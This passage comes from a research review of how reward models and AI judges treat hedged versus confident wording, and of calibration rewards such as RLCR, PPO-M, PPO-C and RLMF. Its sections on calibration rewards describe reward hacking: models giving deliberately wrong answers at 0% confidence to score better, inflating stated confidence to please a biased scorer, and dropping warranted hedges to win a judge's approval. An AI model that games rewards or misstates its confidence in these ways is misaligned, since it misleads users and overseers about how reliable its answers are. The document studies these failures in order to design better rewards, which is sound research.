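gap = b + dH + eR

The question's difficulty and the answer's merits affect both versions, so they cancel unless they change how the scorer reacts to a hedge. If a score follows tone, plain wording raises it by the same amount everywhere, so b is positive and d and e are zero. If it follows warrant, plain wording raises it only where the writer's confidence was high, so d is positive, b is zero or negative, and b + d is positive.

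Leaving out e would give misleading results, because confidence and correctness are usually correlated. Suppose a scorer knows the answers, and plain wording raises the score of a right answer by 1 and lowers the score of a wrong one by 1. If 90% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones are right, the average gap is 0.8 at high confidence and 0 at low confidence. A regression without e would give d = 0.8, even though this scorer ignores the writer's confidence.

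### A worked example

The scores below are invented. Two scorers rate the same eight kinds of answer, and both score right answers 2 points higher than wrong ones on average.

| Answer | Writer's confidence | Tone scorer: plain | Tone scorer: hedged | Gap | Warrant scorer: plain | Warrant scorer: hedged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Right | Low | 4 | 3 | +1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
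| Wrong | High | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Low | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

For the tone scorer, b is 1 and both interactions are zero. For the warrant scorer, b is −1, d is 2 and e is zero, so plain wording lowers the score by 1 point when the writer was unsure and raises it by −1 + 2 = 1 point when the writer was sure.

An ordinary minimal-pair test could easily fail to distinguish these scorers. If 80% of its answers came from a confident writer, the warrant scorer's average gap would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The test would make this scorer look biased towards confident wording even though it treats hedges correctly.

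A reward model's only input is the text, so it has no access to H. It can produce the warrant pattern only by detecting from the question and answer where models tend to be unsure. A positive d across different questions therefore shows that the score responds to visible difficulty. The right test for a scorer that also receives information about the writer would be to compare its scores for identical sentences from writers with different confidence.

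Errors in the confidence estimates make d look smaller. If a fifth of the answers in each confidence group belong in the other, the warrant scorer's gaps shrink to +0.6 and −0.6, and d falls from 2 to 1.2. A small d could therefore result from inaccurate confidence estimates.

The results also depend on how the model's confidence is estimated. Poelitz and colleagues compared several methods on the same GPT-4.1 moves in their puzzle game, where 53% of the moves were right. Average confidence was 97% based on token probabilities and 55% based on the beliefs the model reported when asked. With a fixed cutoff, token probabilities would put far too many moves in the high-confidence group. Splitting the moves at the median confidence would make the groups equal in size, but an overconfident model's high-confidence group would still contain many claims with weak grounds. Because the design uses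 confidence as a stand-in for warrant, it works best with a model that is well calibrated on the test questions.

### A lucky guess stated as fact

The test needs estimates of the model's confidence as well as the correctness of its answers. Suppose a model gives Port Vila and Luganville equal probability and writes "It's Port Vila." The answer is right, but the wording is more certain than the model's estimate justifies. Checking only whether plain wording raises the scores of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones would take less work, but it would count a higher score for this wording as correct. The crossed design classifies the answer as right but held with low confidence, and a score that follows warrant is higher for the hedged version.

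A model may also have good grounds for a wrong answer, for example because normally reliable reference works repeat the same mistake. Unhedged wording is warranted in that case, but a test based on correctness would count a preference for it as a fault. A score that follows correctness and one that follows warrant prefer different wording only on lucky guesses and well-grounded mistakes, so a test has to identify those answers to show which one a score follows.

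A score that follows correctness may still be useful in training. If it rates right answers higher when they are stated plainly and wrong answers higher when they are hedged, as the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec does, a calibrated model scores higher on average by hedging whenever its confidence is low enough. Training on many such scores can therefore teach a model when to hedge, even though the correctness of a single answer can't establish whether its hedge was warranted.

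### Controls

The score gap between two versions measures the effect of tone only if they differ in nothing else that affects the score. Four controls deal with the most likely problems.

| Control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Add a plain version padded to the length of the hedged one | Mistaking a reaction to length for a reaction to doubt |
| Remove replies that give no answer | Counting a penalty on refusals as a penalty on hedges |
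| Have fluent speakers check the sentences | Counting a penalty on odd phrasing as a penalty on hedges |
| Put both versions through the same rewriting process | Attributing other changes in the text to tone |

Length matters most when answers are short. "The answer is Port Vila" has five words, and the hedge that Fein and colleagues used brings it to twelve. "In reply to your question about Vanuatu, the answer is Port Vila" also has twelve words but expresses no doubt. When Fein and colleagues made correct solutions to maths problems much longer, the older OpenAssistant reward model chose them over wrong answers more often, while several newer reward models chose them less often. Length can also confound a measure of tone. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built a score for how lawyerly an answer looks and found that it measured almost nothing but length.

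Unnatural templates can create a penalty on hedging where none exists, as in the pilot of PolyJudge-Uncertain. Mistakes in the answer key are another danger. In the final version of PolyJudge-Uncertain, Datta and Baitalik traced seven of the judge's ten errors on single answers to a key that counted "Luna" as wrong for the Moon. Such mistakes would be especially harmful in a crossed design. If the key wrongly rejects 2% of 900 correct, high-confidence answers, it adds 18 false errors to the 100 real ones.

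Rewriting is harder to control because a language model that turns a hedged answer into a confident one may also tidy the grammar, drop a useful caveat or add a detail. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To test tone this way, one would rewrite a hedged answer as a confident one, rewrite the result as a hedged one, and compare the two rewrites, which would both contain the rewriter's incidental changes. *RATE* used the method to estimate how length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness affect reward model scores, and its estimates differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite.

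EMBER compared GPT-4o's rewrites with the original answers, so the penalty it measured for hedging could come partly from the rewriting itself. That effect is probably small, because GPT-4o also rewrote answers to add strengtheners, and this hardly changed how often judges accepted right answers.

If the hedges on low-confidence answers sound more unsure than the others, d will partly measure the strength of the hedges, so their strength is also worth checking. Yeh and colleagues had several language models rate sentences from 0 to 100 by their linguistic cues, without judging the claims, and the same method could compare the hedges here. Tests in several languages need particular care. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer's wording suggested. The ranges averaged 39–61% for English,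 47–69% for Italian and 34–60% for Japanese.

### Adjusting human votes for style

Crossed designs require new answers and new scores. A cheaper approach is to take existing votes and estimate statistically how much style contributed to them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena did this for its rankings. Those rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model in which each chatbot has a strength. LMSYS added terms for differences in style:

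log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features so that their weights were comparable.

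Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (now Arena) in April 2025, extends the method to emojis and sentiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena suggests that voters may find neutral replies disengaged. With sentiment and emojis included, length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238.

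Neither adjustment covers tone in the sense used here. The instructions for Gemini define positive replies as friendly or cheerful and neutral ones as calm and factual, so "It's Port Vila" and "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure" would probably both count as neutral.

Adding a count of hedges to the regression would give a result that is hard to interpret, because hedged answers may also be wrong more often. Among the answers Sadi and colleagues collected, 36% of the hedged ones were right, compared with about 60% of the unhedged ones. Suppose voters care only about correctness and give a right answer 3 points more than a wrong one. Hedged answers would score about 0.7 points lower on average, even though no voter minded the hedge. The strength terms would control for differences in accuracy between chatbots, but not between one chatbot's good and bad answers.

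LMSYS acknowledges that length can be confounded with quality, since a reply that works through its reasoning may be both longer and better. Randomly varying the style of the replies would remove this confound. But votes on those replies still couldn't show whether voters penalise warranted hedges, because the data would include no measure of the writer's confidence.

### Testing what readers learn

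Researchers can test whether wording helps readers judge what is true, rather than which wording a scorer prefers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts. A reader sees a paragraph and a related question, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reader's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

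Suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% probability to Port Vila and 40% to Luganville. If its wording leads the reader to adopt those probabilities, the expected score is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or about −0.67. If the model writes "It's Port Vila" and the reader assigns 99% to it and 1% to Luganville, the expected score is about −1.85. The confident wording scores lower because it leaves the reader almost certain of something that will be false in 40% of such cases.

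Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to help readers in this way. They first trained it to imitate summaries stating how often each claim appeared in its own repeated answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model standing in for the reader. They trained the comparison model only to give correct answers. The table shows how human readers did on trivia questions.

| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answers (%) | Readers' calibration error (points) |
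|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 59.6 | 40.4 |
| Summaries only | 57.4 | 16.3 |
| Summaries, then reinforcement learning | 60.1 | 11.6 |

In the first row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100, as they would if readers treated every answer as certain. The fully trained model cut the error by more than two-thirds at nearly the same accuracy. On biomedical questions, with a language model as the reader, the error fell less, from 62.0 points to 34.2.

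Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text but probably makes readers rely on it more than usual. Many of the trained model's statements also contained percentages, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether readers correctly interpret phrases such as "I think".

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its readers. In its experiments, 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations.

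Their second experiment is close to a crossed design. The models wrote explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, each in three lengths, and the researchers spread these styles across questions regardless of the models' confidence. Less certain wording lowered readers' confidence, and longer explanations raised it without making readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

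Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated than estimates based on ordinary explanations, and they better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell that a model was probably wrong but didn't know enough to correct it. No participant received matched wording throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on it.

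Poelitz and colleagues also used their puzzle game to test readers. In all three versions below, the AI player described the piece it had chosen.

| Version | How confident the player sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted (%) | Wrong moves accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added hedges | 85.7 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Hedges on about half the wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Hedges where the player reported high uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1 | 50.2 |

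The two hedged versions sounded about equally unsure, so a score that follows tone would rate them similarly. But the difference between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 37 points when the hedges marked errors, about 21 points without hedges, and only 10 points when the hedges followed the player's reported uncertainty.

Reader tests don't show how a reward model would score the same text, and the reward model may penalise the wording that helped readers most. They also can't establish that the wording was honest, because the model that wrote it can misreport its own confidence and still give readers the right figure.

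One could combine the two approaches by running a reward model on the explanations published by Steyvers and colleagues, who also recorded each model's confidence and whether its answers were right. The shortest explanations would work best because they contain only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" or its more confident counterpart. The longer ones differ in content as well as tone. For example, when GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrongly added that they might move in different directions.

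## Can a score be made to reward warranted confidence?

Researchers have tried two ways to repair a score. People who think scorers mistake assurance for quality would remove the effect of tone, so that "It's Port Vila" and "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure" get the same score. Those who blame the marking scheme instead would have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it for giving the right number.

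### Subtracting the hedging direction

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state. Fein and colleagues collected these states for their minimal pairs, subtracted the average plain state from the average hedged one and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. They then replace the internal state h of any new answer with

h − α(p · h)p

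The product p · h measures how far the state points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, one for how right the answer looks and one for how hedged it is, and the score weights them by 2 and −1. An unhedged right answer has the state (1, 0) and scores 2, while its hedged version has the state (1, 1) and scores 1. With α = 1, the formula sets the second number to zero, so both versions score 2.

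In a real reward model, setting α to 1 makes the average gap between hedged and plain versions zero on the answers used to find the direction, but individual gaps can still differ from zero. Fein and colleagues found that, after the correction, all five reward models preferred the plain version when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they had not. This is close to what the researchers' proposed order requires.

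The reversal may look more impressive than it is. Before the correction, Skywork's Llama model scored the plain version higher almost as often when it had ranked the answers wrongly as when it had ranked them correctly. Once the average gap is near zero, a slight difference between these two groups can make the gap positive in one and negative in the other.

The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% both before and after. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty was expressed in each of the responses on which the original and corrected models disagreed. The corrected models preferred responses that expressed more uncertainty, so the effect carried over to ordinary responses. Because average accuracy didn't change, their new choices must have been right about as often as the ones they replaced.

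In the test with confidence labels, the researchers removed a separate direction for each label ("low", "medium" and "high"). The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it got the question right.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
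| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The correlation more than doubled for the larger Qwen model, but full strength badly hurt both Llama models, whose original preferences had been more informative. At α = 1.5, the correlation nearly vanished in every model that had shown one, because a value above 1 overshoots. In the two-number example, it would turn the hedged state into (1, −0.5), which scores 2.5, so the reward model would now favour hedges. A developer would need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each model.

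### Retraining reward models and judges

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs for the preference for high confidence ratings. For PPO-M, they retrain the reward model on four versions of each preference pair, with a high or low rating attached at random to the better answer and to the worse one. The loss is

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The retrained model should therefore favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The table shows how the OpenRLHF reward model changed, calculated from the published counts without ties.

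| What the reward model chose | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High rating on the better answer | 97 | 64 |
| High rating on the worse answer | 94 | 38 |
| Worse answer, when it had the high rating and the better one the low | 52 | 31 |
| Worse answer, no ratings | 17 | 18 |

The reward model now treats the two kinds of answer differently, though it still picks the wrong rating in more than a third of cases.

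PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It strips the rating from the text, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the rating, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains another point if s is 1 and loses a point if s is 0. But the adjustment is linear in s, so the best policy is to set s to 1 whenever the model's expected score is above average and to 0 otherwise, even when its actual confidence in Port Vila is 60%.

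After training on the unmodified reward model, calibration error averaged 40.3 points for Llama and 37.3 for Mistral over the twelve tests of each language model. PPO-M lowered these averages to 31.5 and 29.9, and PPO-C lowered them to 27.1 and 32.4. Accuracy hardly changed. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence and got little better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their average AUROC stayed at 0.56 or 0.57, about where it had been before any PPO.

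The gains may not generalize either. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on trivia questions and reported calibration errors of 32.6 points for PPO-M and 36.1 for PPO-C, compared with 34.6 for a Llama 3 chat model without any confidence training.

Zhou and colleagues retrained judges against all the biases in their list. They had GPT-4o write additional bad answers, each with subtle errors and one of the irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone or invented authority. They then trained the judge to choose the good answer over these. The table shows results for two reward models trained this way, pooled across nine biases.

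| Base model | Training | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, altered pairs (%) | Correct verdicts lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

The loss of correct verdicts fell by about two-thirds, but the accuracy figures suggest that the training overcorrected. A judge that ignored irrelevant features would do equally well on original and altered pairs, but these judges do better on the altered ones. In most of the training examples with an added feature, that feature belonged to the bad answer, so a judge could learn to treat it as a sign of error. Zhou and colleagues don't report the retrained judges' results for assertiveness alone. If the training overcorrected for assertiveness too, the score would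 favour hedging even where it wasn't warranted, and a model trained on it could earn reward by hedging everything, much as the captioning models in *ClaimDiff-RL* did. Adding good answers with an assertive tone to the training data should reduce that risk.

### What a tone-blind score leaves undone

If one of these repairs worked perfectly, tone would no longer affect the score. Training would then, as with right-or-wrong marking, leave the model hedging as often as before.

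A score that ignores tone preserves good hedging where it already exists but can't teach it. It is therefore not much help for a model whose supervised examples were all written in the style of an encyclopedia.

The corrected reward models of Fein and colleagues are more useful than a score that ignored tone would be, because they still respond to tone. They favour hedges on answers they get wrong, so training on them would give a model some incentive to hedge where the scorer predicts an error. The strength of that incentive depends on how closely what the scorer has learned matches what the model has learned.

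### Paying for the right probability

Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

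If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both incentives. Misstating confidence lowers the average score by the square of the error, so a model does best to report its actual confidence. It then scores p² on average, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The table applies this to a model that assigns 60% to Port Vila and 40% to Luganville.

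| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Vila, 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Port Vila, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Port Vila, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Luganville, 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On a single question, this reward can be higher for unwarranted confidence. Port Vila is the capital, so the model that claims 100% earns 1 and the honest one earns 0.84. The honest model comes out ahead only across many questions, because the exaggerating model loses a full point whenever it is wrong. This works without identifying which answers were lucky guesses.

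### When a wrong answer pays

A model can exploit a reward for calibration by giving a plainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Whether this scores better than trying to answer correctly depends on the scoring rule and on how much a right answer is worth.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It pays log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, both of which are zero at best. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an honest model expects

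p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, this is 0.3 − 0.36 − 0.25, or about −0.31. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Honest answer, squared error | Honest answer, logarithmic score | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, the trick raises the model's expected score on every question where it is less than about 65% sure of its answer. The model that is 60% sure of Port Vila would therefore expect a higher score if it named a town in France instead.

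The proof by Damani and colleagues requires that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence, q. With the squared error, the right answer earns 2q more, which is never negative. With the logarithmic score, it earns 1 + log(q/(1 − q)) more, which is negative when q is below 27%. Making right answers worth 5 points would confine the trick to questions where the model is less than about 2% sure, but no finite number of points would remove it.

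With the squared-error penalty, a right answer must earn at least one point to keep the expected score from going negative for a model that reports its true chance p of being right. If a right answer earned only half a point, that model's expected score would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues tried both rules on a guessing game in which a model sees a few draws from five options and predicts the next. The model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave such an answer almost every time, so it made no correct predictions and had a calibration error of zero. The model trained with the squared error predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

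The logarithmic version didn't collapse on questions that require combining several passages of text. It got 59.5% right, slightly less than the squared-error version. A model can exploit a reward only if it happens to try the trick during training, and the guessing game's prompt offered the invalid answer.

Average accuracy may not reveal the problem, however, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly only on questions it would probably have got wrong anyway loses very little accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study rewards that use one function of stated confidence for right answers and another for wrong ones. They call a scheme hackable if it can reward a model for answering wrongly to improve its calibration, and they give methods for constructing schemes that can't. In their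 experiments on practical datasets, hackable schemes led to selective hacking, while non-hackable ones resisted it.

Tan and colleagues also order several reward schemes from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, and find that models trained with them tend to err in the corresponding direction. The choice of reward can therefore affect calibration even without reward hacking.

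### What training on these rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The table shows results on the kind of question used in training and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets (%) | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
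|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers, half a point for abstaining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Right answers and calibration (RLCR) | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Calibration only | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement in AUROC matters as much, because it shows that the model's confidence figures had begun to separate right answers from wrong ones. The last row shows the purest form of the trick from the previous section. With no reward for right answers, the model produced empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

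Giving half a point for "I don't know" helped much less than RLCR. The half-point reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below a threshold, not to state that confidence as a number.

The RLCR model also wrote a short analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a confidence figure. Without that step, its calibration error was 0.09. The ordinary model's error was 0.34 even when it was asked to write such an analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

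The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one of these questions, the confidence levels it assigned them often added up to more than 100%. RLCR helped less with Qwen3-8B, a newer model, lowering the error on familiar questions only from 0.36 to 0.23.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but prevent the model from changing its answer to improve its score. The model answers first, and training then adjusts only how it states its confidence in that answer. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B fell from 34.6 points to 2.3 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

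The rise in AUROC suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. Some of that information was probably specific to trivia. On medical exam questions, which the training didn't cover, calibration error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5, but AUROC reached only 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error didn't improve.

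### From a number to words

Rewards like RLCR's apply to the stated confidence number, not to the prose around it. "It's Port Vila" followed by "Confidence: 60%" satisfies RLCR, but a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell that the model is unsure.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents RLMF, a method that first trains a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. It rewards scores that match the model's own confidence, estimated by repeated sampling. It also rewards accuracy and ordinary calibration, so that the model isn't rewarded for faithfully reporting a badly mistaken confidence. In a separate step, another language model rewrites the answer, choosing hedges to fit each score.

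The "metacognitive" part is an additional prediction. The model estimates what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and RLMF compares this estimate with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

If an answer's scores are more faithful than the average for that question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. An estimate of 90% when the actual share is 60% gives Z = 0.91 and a multiplier of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect estimate.

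The table shows average faithfulness across ten sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Same rewards without the multiplier, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, after rewriting into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Rewriting lost almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to elicit faithful hedges. Human judges found the rewritten hedges more natural and more helpful than those from an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons.

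The advantage over training without the multiplier is harder to interpret. The multiplier is usually close to 2, so it also nearly doubles the weight on above-average faithfulness, and that alone may explain some of the gain.

Liu and colleagues trained only on PopQA, a set of factual questions, yet faithfulness improved on all of the other nine sets, including mathematics. The two models evidently had usable information about their own uncertainty while writing a single answer, but their wording reflected it poorly before training.

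RLMF doesn't show that a model will keep its hedges when trained on an ordinary learned score. The rewriting happens after training, so no reward model scores the hedged text. Band and colleagues used a reward that scores a reader's forecasts, which comes closer to rewarding the words themselves.

### Calibration rewards with a biased scorer

Developers often train a chatbot on several rewards at once, and a preference for confidence in one of them can undo the calibration reward. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of k × q, so that an answer earns more the higher its stated confidence. The expected total is then

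p² − (q − p)² + kq

which is highest at q = p + k/2. With k = 0.2, the model that is 60% sure does best to claim 70%. Exaggerating by ten points costs only 0.01 under the squared error, and the bonus pays 0.02 for it.

Any smooth proper scoring rule penalizes small exaggerations of confidence only slightly, so even a mild preference for confidence in the reward model will distort the stated figures. Several of the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested had a strong preference. A developer who rewards calibration therefore also has a reason to remove the preference for confidence, or at least to hide the stated figure from the reward model, as PPO-C does.

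### Answers that nobody can check

The calibration reward requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. Damani and colleagues trained on questions with short reference answers and on mathematics problems that a program could check. Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer that can be checked this way. Advice on changing careers, for example, isn't right or wrong in a way that would give "70% sure" a definite meaning.

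PPO-M and PPO-C avoid the problem by using preferences instead of correctness, so they also cover open-ended answers. But whether an answer is better than another, or better than average, doesn't determine whether it is correct. When both answers in a pair are correct, PPO-M still trains the reward model to favour low confidence on the less helpful one.

An AI judge could supply the mark, but tone might then affect the reward again through c. A judge with GPT-4o's acceptance rates in EMBER, where GPT-4o had an answer key, would accept a plain answer from the 60% model with probability 0.63 and a hedged one with probability 0.49. If the model stated these probabilities as its confidence, it would score 0.39 on average with the plain answer and 0.24 with the hedged one, so it would do better to drop the hedge. It would also do better to state 63% confidence than 60%, because the reward now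 trains it to predict the judge's verdict.

For short answers, the remedy is to show the judge only the answer itself. RLCR has the model write its answer in a separate field, where an answer like "Port Vila" is worded neither confidently nor hesitantly. In a long explanation, the claims are harder to separate from how confidently the writer states them.

### Doubt as a way to avoid answering

A score that doesn't require an answer may not reward a model for giving one. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and response length. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly marked answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

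Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but the experiment is weak evidence that models use doubt to increase their reward. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and the answer was supposed to come last. It didn't favour hedging or declining to answer. By the end of training, responses filled the whole limit, so many answers may have been cut off. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

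The study does show how a harmful change can look like an improvement. Among the responses that gave an answer, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, though the later figure rests on only about 35 responses. A developer who tracked only this measure might have thought the model had become more careful.

RLCR favors guessing over giving up, but only very weakly on the hardest questions. If a model reports its confidence honestly, a guess with probability p of being right earns p² on average, while giving up earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.0025 points, so even a small competing incentive, such as a length penalty, could make giving up score higher.
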